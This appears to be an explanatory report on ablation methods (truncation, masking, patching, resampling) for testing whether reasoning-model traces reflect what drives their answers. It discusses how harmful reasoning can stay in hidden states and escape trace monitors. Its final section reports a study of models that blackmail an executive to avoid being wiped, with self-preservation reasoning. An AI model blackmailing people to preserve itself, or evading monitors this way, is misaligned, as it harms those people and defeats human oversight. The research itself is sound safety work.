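# Cutting a Model's Reasoning Trace to Find What Drives Its Answer

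## How written reasoning and hidden computation can both produce an answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving its final answer. The trace may record how the model reached that answer, but the model also computes a great deal that it never writes down, so the written steps may not be the ones that mattered. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. One direct way to test it is ablation, which means removing part of the trace or part of the internal computation and checking whether the answer changes.

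### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both the reasoning trace and the final answer.

Most of the models in this report have a few dozen layers between the input and the scores for the next token. At each token's position, the model holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer reads and adds to. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the hidden state at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token. Whatever the model works out in the layers that follow is stored in the hidden state, and after the last layer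 one fixed multiplication turns it into scores for the next token.

Tokens pass information to later tokens through attention. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value from a token's hidden state. Later tokens match against the key and take up the value's content when the match is good. The model stores keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. A token in the trace therefore affects what follows both through the word itself and through its stored keys and values, which hold some of what the model was computing when it wrote the word. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the second effect. They trained models to write a short summary after each block of reasoning and then hid the block. The summary's stored keys and values had been computed while the block was still visible. Recomputing them without the block lowered accuracy on the AIME 2024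 mathematics contest by 15 percentage points.

A feature is a direction in the hidden states that represents a recognisable concept, and it is active when a hidden state points noticeably in that direction. Two tools for finding features recur in this literature. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that splits a hidden state into a small number of active features. The J-lens, according to Anthropic's plain-language account, finds the internal pattern for each word that makes the model more likely to say that word later. When the Anthropic team gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. "Spider" is a hidden concept here, meaning a feature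 that influences the answer without appearing in the written text.

Much of a model's computation can happen internally, but it writes a trace partly because of its architecture. Information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but it can return from a late layer to an early one only by becoming a token that the model then reads as input. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the trace, which acts as the model's working memory. They add that some of the reasoning on a hard task has to appear in the trace, but other relevant reasoning may not.

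### Three routes from question to answer

Suppose a user gives a model a four-option exam question and mentions that her supervisor favours option C. The model answers C. It could have reached that answer in three ways.

The model may work through the facts of the question in its trace, conclude C, and then answer C because of that written reasoning. In this case, called the stated route, a reader of the trace can see the reasoning that produced the answer.

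The supervisor's opinion may also influence the trace without appearing in it. The model recalls the facts that favour C, omits a fact that favours A, and never double-checks. Each sentence is defensible, and the answer follows from the trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call this "nudged reasoning" in *Thought Branches* and provide good evidence for it. They collected traces that a model had written with a hint in the prompt but that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the opening sentences of each trace. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model ended on the hinted answer. The change was usually a gradual increase rather than a jump at any one sentence. The token "Wait", with which such models often begin to reconsider, appeared 30% less often in the hinted traces.

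In the remaining case, the bypass, the opinion reaches the answer without going through the written reasoning. The trace might be neutral, or even lean towards A, and the model still answers C, perhaps because its hidden computation had already selected C before the trace began. Researchers who use terms from causal statistics call this influence a direct effect, and influence that passes through the trace an indirect effect.

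A reasoning trace can be incomplete without the model hiding anything. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats the trace as one more intermediate representation, which training shapes because it helps produce a rewarded output. The trace can lose distinctions that matter only to an outside reader because the model doesn't have to write them down to do the task.

The route matters for monitoring, in which an automated system reads traces for signs of intended misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues warn that a trace can look benign when the harmful reasoning happens in the hidden states. On the stated route, the trace contains the evidence a monitor needs. When there is a nudge, the trace shows only the slanted reasoning that results, and on the bypass it may contain no evidence at all.

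### What each cut closes

The crudest cut deletes some or all of the trace's text and makes the model answer from what is left. This closes both the stated route and the nudge, since both run through the written words. A bypass that runs straight from the prompt to the answer survives. But a bypass can also run through hidden states at the trace's own positions, and ordinary deletion removes those states along with the text. Deletion also removes the computation that the extra tokens made possible. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues for separating the content of a trace from the extra processing that any additional tokens allow, and points to tasks on which meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of a trace. If accuracy falls after a deletion, the deleted sentences may therefore have mattered for what they said or only for the processing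 their tokens allowed.

A less disruptive method leaves the text in place and stops later tokens from attending to part of it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this one sentence at a time, masking attention to the sentence in every layer and measuring how far the model's predictions for each later sentence shifted. The mask blocks any information that later tokens would get directly from the chosen sentence, whether or not the sentence states it. It doesn't remove information that has already shaped the wording of other sentences, so it will mostly miss an influence spread thinly over the whole trace. The method also assumes that the model still behaves more or less normally with some of its attention masked, so the team checked the results against a different method. The two agreed modestly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20.

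Activation patching can replace the hidden states at a trace's positions while leaving its words in place. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) ran a model with and without a trace, then copied hidden states from the run without it into the trace's positions in the other run. They compared the resulting drop in the answer's probability with the drop from patching an equal number of randomly chosen positions elsewhere. The patch blocks all information still passing through the trace's positions at that layer, including computation that isn't written in the trace. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, patching the trace lowered the answer's probability by almost no more than patching random positions did. They call this a "bypass regime" but warn that the model may have read the trace in earlier layers and moved its content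 to other positions before the patch. The trace can therefore have mattered a great deal even if patching it at one layer has almost no specific effect.

The narrowest cut removes a single feature by subtracting its direction from the model's hidden states. If the ablation is active while the model writes its trace, it blocks both the feature's influence on the text and its direct influence on the answer. If the trace is already written and fixed, and the ablation is active only while the model produces its answer, it blocks only the direct influence, because the feature has already influenced the text. In both cases, the written reasoning can still affect the answer, unless that reasoning depends on the same feature, as it often may.

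### An active feature is not yet a cause

Looking at which features are active can't replace cutting as a way to find a model's hidden reasoning, because a feature can be active without the answer depending on it. In the Anthropic experiments, the team showed a model a passage in Spanish and set it several kinds of task. The feature for "Spanish" was active at similar rates in all of them. The team then overwrote it with "French". When asked to name the language of the passage, the model now said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked simply to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though the "Spanish" feature had been similarly active in that task.

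Finding a feature that is active both when the model reasons in writing and when it answers immediately is also weak evidence that the feature affects the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in five models and compared it with how the answer changed when they ablated the shared features. High overlap raised the chance of a large causal effect by only 8% over the base rate.

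To test whether a feature affects the answer, researchers have to change the feature and observe the result. They also need a control, because damaging any part of a network may lower its accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives a clear example. Ablating nine selected features lowered a model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine others of similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average over twenty repetitions.

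### Cutting the trace and the concept together

In the invented exam question, suppose a researcher has found a feature for the supervisor's preference and wants to know how much of the answer C is due to that concept and how much to the trace. The researcher ablates the feature only at the answer, after the trace is written, so the trace stays fixed. Making either cut, both or neither gives four conditions. The table shows two sets of made-up results for the probability that the model answers C.

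| Condition | First invented case | Second invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and concept intact | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trace cut | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Concept ablated | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Both removed | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first case, cutting the trace lowers the score by 0.10 whether the concept is present (0.90 to 0.80) or absent (0.35 to 0.25). Ablating the concept lowers it by 0.55 with or without the trace. The two losses add up to 0.65, the full drop from 0.90 to 0.25, which is the score expected from guessing among four options. The concept accounts for about 85% of the improvement over guessing and the trace accounts for the rest, so someone who read the trace as the explanation of the answer would be mostly wrong.

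Single cuts are misleading in the second case. Removing only the trace causes a loss of 0.02, and removing only the concept causes a loss of 0.04, so a researcher who made only these cuts might report that neither matters. Yet removing both causes a loss of 0.65, because either route is enough by itself to produce the answer. The effect of the trace therefore depends on whether the concept is present, rising from 0.02 when it is to 0.61 when it is not.

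Could this be an artefact of measuring near the top of the scale, where probabilities have little room to move? Log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement, do not flatten out in that way. On that scale the single cuts in the second case cost about 0.20 and 0.38, and the double cut costs 3.30. The redundancy is still there. (The tidy addition in the first case does loosen somewhat: 0.81 and 2.82 against 3.30.)

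Wang and colleagues come closest to this design with real models. They ran each question with and without a trace, then ablated features that were active in both runs. The answer's probability fell by a similarly large amount in each. Because they chose shared features, they mostly found places where the two routes had already merged, and their experiment was not designed to detect a concept that works on only one route.

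Philosophers of causation call the second case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks strike at once, and either one alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something whose absence would have changed the outcome, neither throw was a cause. Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have shattered the bottle only if hers had missed. Billy's throw is then a backup, with no visible effect unless the main cause is removed.

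Language models do show something like the backup. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that other parts of a network compensate when researchers ablate one part, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect in many later layers of different models, though it was noisy and varied in degree. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that anything switches on. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they studied how four models judge whether statements are true, which depends largely on one or two neurons in each model. Many later components already counteracted those neurons in the intact model. When the neurons are weakened, this counteraction weakens in proportion, which looks like repair from outside. Under either explanation, the loss after removing one part understates how much that part was contributing.

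All of that evidence concerns components inside the network. It doesn't show that a written trace and a hidden concept back each other up in the same way. Mueller also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, as in the first case. It seems reasonable to expect an experiment to rule out the second case, without assuming it is common.

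Ruling out this possibility requires the fourth condition, with both parts removed, and the number of conditions grows quickly. One trace and one concept make four conditions, while one trace and nine concepts make 1,024. Mueller suggests searching greedily, adding one part at a time to the set being ablated, and also testing in the other direction, by putting a concept into a run that lacks it. In the second invented case, restoring the concept when both parts are missing would raise the answer from 0.25 to 0.88, revealing a cause that looked negligible under ablation.

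## Cutting the trace short and forcing an answer

The end of a trace is the easiest part to remove. A researcher deletes everything after a chosen sentence and makes the model respond at once, which gives a forced answer. If the forced answer matches the one the model gave after its full trace, that suggests the deleted text was unnecessary, and a different answer suggests that something in the text mattered, but both inferences are weaker than they look.

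### Early tests on four-sentence traces

Lanham, Chen and colleagues established this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question, averaging about four sentences each. They cut each trace short after each sentence in turn, asked for an answer, and counted how often it matched the answer from the full trace. For each question set, they plotted the share of matches against the share of the trace kept and measured the area above the curve. An area of zero would mean that no cut changed an answer.

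The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the area was 0.44, and the trace changed more than 60% of answers. On ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, the area was 0.02. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, had the second-highest area (0.26), but the trace raised accuracy there by only one percentage point, so it must have changed many answers, about as often for the worse as for the better.

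Lanham and colleagues also edited the traces in other ways. They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there, which ranked the question sets in nearly the same order as the cuts had. They replaced the trace with dots to test whether extra tokens help merely by giving the model more computation, and found no gain in accuracy. Finally, they had a language model reword the opening of the trace without seeing the question, to test whether the exact phrasing encoded information that only the original model could use, and accuracy hardly changed.

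In Lanham and colleagues' most quoted result, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight question sets. On addition problems, models changed their answers less when they were larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. It seems safer to say that larger models needed their traces less. A model that can add two numbers without writing anything down may still write an accurate account of how it added them. The team concedes that reasoning that comes after the conclusion can still be faithful.

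The filler result does not hold everywhere, and the filler-token tasks mentioned earlier are exceptions. The size comparison is weak evidence about current models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write traces of hundreds or thousands of tokens. The basic method still works well on these models, and their longer traces give researchers many more places to cut.

On these longer traces, the answer often settles well before the end. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* tracks how a model's predicted answer switches as the trace grows. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its eventual answer. This probably overestimates the waste, because the count starts at the first match even if the model later switches to another answer and then back.

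A model can settle on its answer early without knowing it from the start. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after their first reasoning step and found that they already had the correct answer in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right, so on those problems, at least, the models needed some of their trace.

### Finding the sentence where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the exact sentence. They collected traces from three reasoning models with public weights (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They split each trace into sentences and built a series of prompts: the question alone, the question with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on up to the full trace.

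After each partial trace, they inserted the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they then added "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of a box, the usual format for a final answer in mathematics. The model then had to fill in the box. They always took the model's most probable continuation, so each partial trace yielded one forced answer.

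For each forced answer, the team checked whether it was equivalent to the answer from the full trace, so that 3/2 would match 1.5. They also recorded the model's confidence, using the probability of the answer's first token. They set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no trace and its confidence with the full trace. If those were 0.20 and 0.96, the threshold would be 0.58. This gives three stages of answer formation:

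- **No-guess:** confidence is at or below the threshold.
- **Mid-guess:** confidence is above the threshold, but the answer differs from the final one.
- **Final-guess:** confidence is above the threshold, and the answer matches the final one.

To select traces that helped the model reach its answer, the team excluded a trace if the model could answer correctly without it, or if the full trace raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one. If the final answer is 49, for example, a high probability for the token "4" could mean that the model is about to write 420.

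The study can't estimate how common bypasses are because it excludes questions that the model can answer without a trace, where a bypass is easiest to find. The exclusions also guarantee that confidence rises somewhere in each remaining trace, but not that it rises all at once.

The model's confidence in its answer usually jumped at a single sentence. In 3,119 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the largest rise at one sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call that sentence the commitment boundary. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the threshold in every trace they evaluated.

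The text before the boundary looks like real deliberation. Many traces passed through mid-guesses, which the model gave an average probability of 0.69 and then abandoned. Different traces for the same problem tended to share the same wrong guesses. The text after the boundary often looks like deliberation too. Words such as "wait" and "but" open sentences about as often there as before it, so a reader can't use them to tell whether the answer is still open.

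Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To check this, they corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for the AIME 2025 contest, shifting each chosen number by up to five. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary.

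| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer unchanged, corruption before the boundary | Answer unchanged, corruption after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the later text also has an influence, since corrupting it at the higher rate changed 28% of the answers. "Epiphenomenal" is therefore too strong a word for the later text. The model can answer without it when the earlier text is intact, but when the later text is present and corrupted, it sometimes leads the model to a wrong answer.

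### Stopping at the boundary

Finding the boundary this way takes a lot of compute because it requires forcing an answer after every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts which of the three stages the model is in from its hidden states at the ends of recent sentences. They trained it on MATH-500 traces and stopped the model once the probe predicted "final-guess" for two sentences in a row.

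The paper's headline result is that this shortens traces by up to 55% with negligible loss. That is the median saving for Gemma on MATH-500 and for Qwen3-14B on its best unfamiliar task. In a quarter of Gemma's MATH-500 traces, the probe missed the boundary entirely. The paper's conclusion gives a lower maximum of 35%, which matches the results for gpt-oss-20b.

Stopping early lowered accuracy somewhat. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first "final-guess" prediction saved 39% of tokens but kept only 89% of its full-trace accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On logic puzzles, which the probe had not seen in training, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of tokens. Some of this loss presumably comes from the probe firing before the model has settled on an answer. Still, the probe beat the simple policy of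 cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length, so the hidden states contain usable information about when the model has settled.

### Corrupting a step before the cut

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) introduced an error into one step of a trace, deleted everything after that step, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer weakened. In a word problem, "15 × 2 = 30" might become "15 × 2 = 32".

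Their score starts from the logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens. They take the logit of the correct answer and subtract the highest logit among all other tokens. They then divide by the typical spread of that model's logits, so that models with different output scales become comparable. Call the resulting margin *M*. The faithfulness score is:

score = 100 × (*M* with the clean trace − *M* with the corrupted trace) / |*M* with the clean trace|

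If corruption reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score of 100 means the correct answer has lost its whole lead, and a higher score means another token now leads. A negative score means the corruption increased the correct answer's lead.

Ye and colleagues tested three models on bracket matching, logic puzzles with invented words (PrOntoQA) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), using 100 examples per task. They averaged the score at each step and defined the reasoning horizon as the step with the highest average, excluding the first step. They place this horizon 70–85% of the way through the trace and argue that later steps add little to the answer or even harm it.

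| Model | Bracket matching: score, horizon | Invented-word logic: score, horizon | Word problems: score, horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0, step 11 of 12 | 20.6, step 16 of 16 | 96.7, step 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5, step 11 of 12 | 84.3, step 16 of 16 | 96.1, step 5 of 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5, step 9 of 12 | −52.5, step 11 of 16 | 61.5, step 6 of 8 |

Only three of the nine horizons fall within the 70–85% range, so it doesn't describe these results well. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there is no later reasoning for the model to ignore.

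Gemma shows the opposite effect on the logic puzzles. It answers 99% of them correctly, but corrupting and cutting its trace makes it favour the correct answer more. The effect grows from −22.9 to −120.2 past the horizon. Ye and colleagues interpret this to mean that Gemma has already computed the answer and that its trace interferes. They may be right, and this would be a striking example of a bypass. But Gemma scores 61.5 on word problems, so the reversal can't be a general property of the model. The design also introduces an error and shortens the trace at the same time, so without matching cuts that leave the last step correct, it's hard to tell which change helps Gemma.

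Low scores are ambiguous in the same way. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score at some step could mean that the model barely relies on that step, or that the earlier steps were already enough. High scores late in the trace also have an ordinary explanation. In a word problem, corrupting a late step means that the last thing the model reads before it answers is a wrong number close to the final result.

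### Removing the stated answer

The model may mainly copy the answer from the end of its trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* supports this for finished traces. Models needed their intermediate steps while writing a trace, but when they read a completed one, they tended to use the answer stated in it rather than work through the steps again. An answer forced near the end of a trace might then depend on one sentence beginning "So the answer is".

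Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested this by deleting such sentences. One model wrote an explanation for each question, then another model (or, in some pairings, the same one) read the fixed explanation and answered. Removing every explicit statement of the answer cut roughly 3–11% of the words. In the pairing they report for this test, accuracy did not detectably change on two question sets and fell by about half a percentage point on a third.

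They then trimmed more and more text from the end of the explanations. Accuracy declined smoothly, almost in a straight line, so useful information seems to be spread through the explanation. If most of it were in a concluding passage, accuracy should have dropped sharply once that passage was gone.

These results are compatible with the preference for stated answers. A model may follow the stated answer when there is one and reach the same answer from the rest of the text when there isn't. As with Suzy and Billy's rocks, either part of the trace would be sufficient without the other. This is a conjecture, since the evidence comes from separate studies, but it would explain why deleting answer statements has so little effect.

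The smooth decline doesn't necessarily conflict with the sudden jumps that Scalena and colleagues found. If the answer to one question changes when a tenth of the text is missing and the answer to another changes when half is missing, the average over hundreds of questions will decline gradually even though each answer changes abruptly. The setups also differ. Wang and Wei's models read explanations as fixed context, while Scalena and colleagues kept only traces that had made a large difference.

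Another result from Wang and Wei matters more for interpreting a cut. In one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, accuracy was 49.9% without an explanation and 84.2% with it. Accuracy was still 83.5% when the sentences were shuffled and 69.6% when all the words were. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. The reading model was evidently drawing relevant evidence from the explanation, with little need to follow the argument step by step. Deleting half of such a text therefore takes evidence away from the model, whether or not it was following the reasoning.

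### What else changes when the trace is cut

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize truncation in *CRoS* because a cut meant to test whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning also removes information, and the score can't separate the two effects. They inserted a single sentence revealing the answer into reasoning traces and varied its position, leaving the reasoning steps unchanged. The early-answering score, which is based on Lanham and colleagues' test, ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where the sentence was.

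They also used the score as a training reward, which exposes its weaknesses more clearly. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on puzzles with reinforcement learning. All versions received a reward for correct answers, and some received an extra one when cutting the trace changed a correct answer or lowered its probability. If the score measured good reasoning, the extra reward should have produced traces that explained the answers better.

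The model learned to write shorter traces, averaging 350 tokens with the early-answering reward and 316 with the probability-based version, compared with 1,890 when it was rewarded only for correctness. The share of informative steps fell from 52% to 41% with the first reward and 31% with the second. On unfamiliar puzzles, the model scored 34.2% with either reward, below its 37.0% before training. When a planted hint changed its answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace in only 4.8% of cases with the first reward and 10.7% with the second, compared with 18.8% when it was rewarded only for correctness.

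Yu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a trace with little useful content leaves the model close to guessing, and that a guess changes easily when anything in the prompt changes. A high truncation score can therefore come from a trace that explains almost nothing.

Their alternative is to score a trace by shuffling its reasoning steps, which keeps the information but changes the order. Training on that score raised hint acknowledgement to 34.0% and accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles to 46.8%, but it also made the model follow misleading hints more often and refuse unanswerable questions less often. If order matters as little as Wang and Wei found, a shuffling score will miss much of what a trace contributes. The score seems better as a training signal than as a measure of how much an answer depends on its trace.

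A cut can also change the answer by putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B as it followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, almost always towards speaking. Some of the changes caused by the cut may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input rather than dependence on the missing half.

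With its reasoning mode switched off, the same model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Disrupting the reasoning seems to push it back towards this default. Mendi and Bent conclude that the raw figure for truncation greatly overstates how much the answers depend on the content of the reasoning. They estimate the retained half's contribution as the difference between the two conditions, 12.6 percentage points.

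The control is useful but imperfect because filler removes all the content as well as breaking the format, so the 40.3% doesn't measure the effect of format alone. A cleaner test would keep the content and disturb only the format. The 12.6 points are better evidence, since they show that real reasoning stabilizes the decision more than meaningless text does. Mendi and Bent also tried rewarding the model when truncation changed its decision. In three training runs, the controlled effect was between 6 and 11 points, no better than before training.

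Finally, the model may keep reasoning after the researcher cuts its trace short. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning phase partway through traces from four models. Sometimes the model continued reasoning where its answer should have been, wrote "Wait" a few times, and then produced a second end marker. In two of the models, this happened in under 3% of cases on average. In the other two, it happened in 16–34%, depending on the model and on how the team chose the stopping point. In the model they examined most closely, it never happened when the model ended its reasoning naturally, and it became more common as the cut removed more of the trace.

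When Koh and colleagues suppressed the extra reasoning by increasing later tokens' attention to the inserted marker, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH-500 problems where one model had continued reasoning. Without that intervention, a researcher would have credited the shortened trace with answers that came partly from reasoning after the cut.

The problem can largely be avoided by starting a boxed answer immediately after the marker, which reduced the rate of continued reasoning in that model from 16.3% to 1.6% with no loss of accuracy. Scalena and colleagues used the same kind of prompt and capped the response at 64 tokens, so hidden extra reasoning is unlikely to explain the boundary they found. They acknowledge that their prompt pushes the model to commit when it might otherwise have kept reasoning. A forced answer may therefore not be one the model had already settled on.

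### What an unchanged answer proves

In the earlier exam question, the user's supervisor favours option C. If a researcher cuts a ten-sentence trace after the third sentence, uses a prompt that prevents further reasoning, and the model still answers C, this is good evidence that the model didn't need the last seven sentences. It could reach C from the question, the first three sentences and the forcing prompt.

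The last seven sentences may still have influenced the answer in the original run. They may have provided a second way to reach C that was sufficient on its own, and an error in them could have changed the answer, as the corrupted numbers did in gpt-oss-20b's traces.

The result also doesn't show why the model chose C. The forced answer would be the same whether the model reached C by the stated route, a nudge or a bypass, or remembered it from training.

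The researcher can't settle the matter by reading the three remaining sentences, because, as *Reasoning Theater* (2026) points out, a forced answer can also draw on the hidden states behind them. Those states may hold information about the supervisor that the sentences leave out.

Cutting all ten sentences would remove those states too. If the model still answered C, it could reach C from the prompt alone, so the trace would not have been necessary. But the prompt contains both the facts and the supervisor's preference, and we couldn't tell from the forced answer which of them led to C. The model also might not have chosen C in advance. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that signals which predict an answer before the trace begins may represent concepts such as plausibility, which the model uses to work out the answer when it needs one. A model that finds C very plausible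 would give the same forced answer at every cut as a model that has already chosen C.

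## Removing one sentence and letting the model continue

A forced answer can show that a model didn't need the text after a cut, but not what one particular sentence contributed. Deleting only that sentence tests its contribution more directly, but the later sentences may still repeat it, build on it or state its result, because the model had it in context when writing them. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists this test among its negative results and attributes the outcome to redundancy, since the model could recover the correct answer from the other steps even without an important one.

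Deleting the later text as well, and letting the model continue, removes these leftovers, but the model may then write the same idea again. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) describes this in agents, which are models that work through a task by making a series of calls to software. One model made more calls after losing its earlier reasoning and still succeeded, so it was apparently redoing the lost work. An abrupt deletion can also disrupt the model. R1-Distill-14B had a looping rate of 66.4% when the deletion came partway through a session, but 22.7% when its history was missing from the start.

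A researcher could instead type in a replacement sentence, but the model might never have written that sentence there, so its reaction may be weak evidence of how it normally reasons. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model write many replacements itself.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

The basic method comes from Bogdan and colleagues. They cut a trace just before a chosen sentence and let the model write the rest 100 times, then do the same with the trace cut just after the sentence. If the two sets of continuations lead to different answers, the sentence affected the answer.

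One example is a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially heads toward the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13 it switches to converting the number to decimal first, and continuations from there reach the correct answer, 19, far more often. Forced answers don't show this change, because sentence 13 only begins a calculation and the model doesn't yet have the result. The same contrast appeared across the study's 20 traces, which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B generated for ten difficult math problems. Forced answers gave the most weight to calculations, while resampling gave more to sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step.

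If the model often replaces the removed sentence with a paraphrase, the two sets of continuations will look alike even when the sentence matters. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning. They use an embedding model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the lists using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists align. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below the median for all such pairs in the data.

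The resulting measure is counterfactual importance. For a sentence *S*:

importance(*S*) = D[ p(answer | *S* replaced by a dissimilar sentence) ‖ p(answer | *S* kept) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all possible answers *a*, of P(*a*) × ln(P(*a*)/Q(*a*)). It is zero when the distributions are identical.

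### Following an idea that comes back

This filter checks only the first new sentence, and the model may bring the idea back ten sentences later. Macar and colleagues measure how persistently it does so with a resilience score:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence that is most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, count one return, cut just before that new sentence and let the model continue again.
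4. Stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

If an idea returns at sentence 9, returns again at sentence 15 and then stays away, its score is 2.

Their stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations from which the idea is completely absent:

importance++(*S*) = D[ p(answer | nothing similar to *S* from that point on) ‖ p(answer | *S* kept) ]

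The exam question shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose the fourth sentence of the trace rules out option A because a law changed in 1998. When the researcher keeps that sentence, 80 of 100 continuations end on C. When the researcher removes it, the 100 new continuations divide as follows (all counts are invented):

- In 50, the new fourth sentence is a paraphrase of the old one, and 40 of these end on C.
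- In 30, the new fourth sentence is different but the point about the law turns up later, and 24 of these end on C.
- In 20, the point never turns up, and 6 of these end on C.

| Continuations counted | Number | Share ending on C | Divergence from the 80% with the sentence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 70% | 0.03 |
| Those with a dissimilar fourth sentence | 50 | 60% | 0.10 |
| Those in which the idea never returns | 20 | 30% | 0.58 |

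With all continuations included, the sentence looks almost irrelevant. With only the last 20, it looks decisive.

The last figure, 0.58, may exaggerate what the idea itself contributes, because those 20 continuations may be unusual in other ways. A continuation that settles on A after two sentences is unlikely to explain why A is wrong, so whatever led the model towards A may also have kept the point about the law out of the text.

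### Plans and stated motives in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario from Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. It can learn from the inbox that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

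The team tested four models: two from the Qwen family, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a Llama-based Nemotron model. For each, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown. It also labelled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or expressing self-preservation.

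Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, typically disappearing after one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure, which excludes continuations in which the idea came back. If the outcome were split evenly between blackmail and no blackmail, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Planning sentences were harder to remove but had a larger effect once they were gone. This difference appeared only on the stricter measure, since the ordinary counterfactual measure gave all the categories roughly similar scores.

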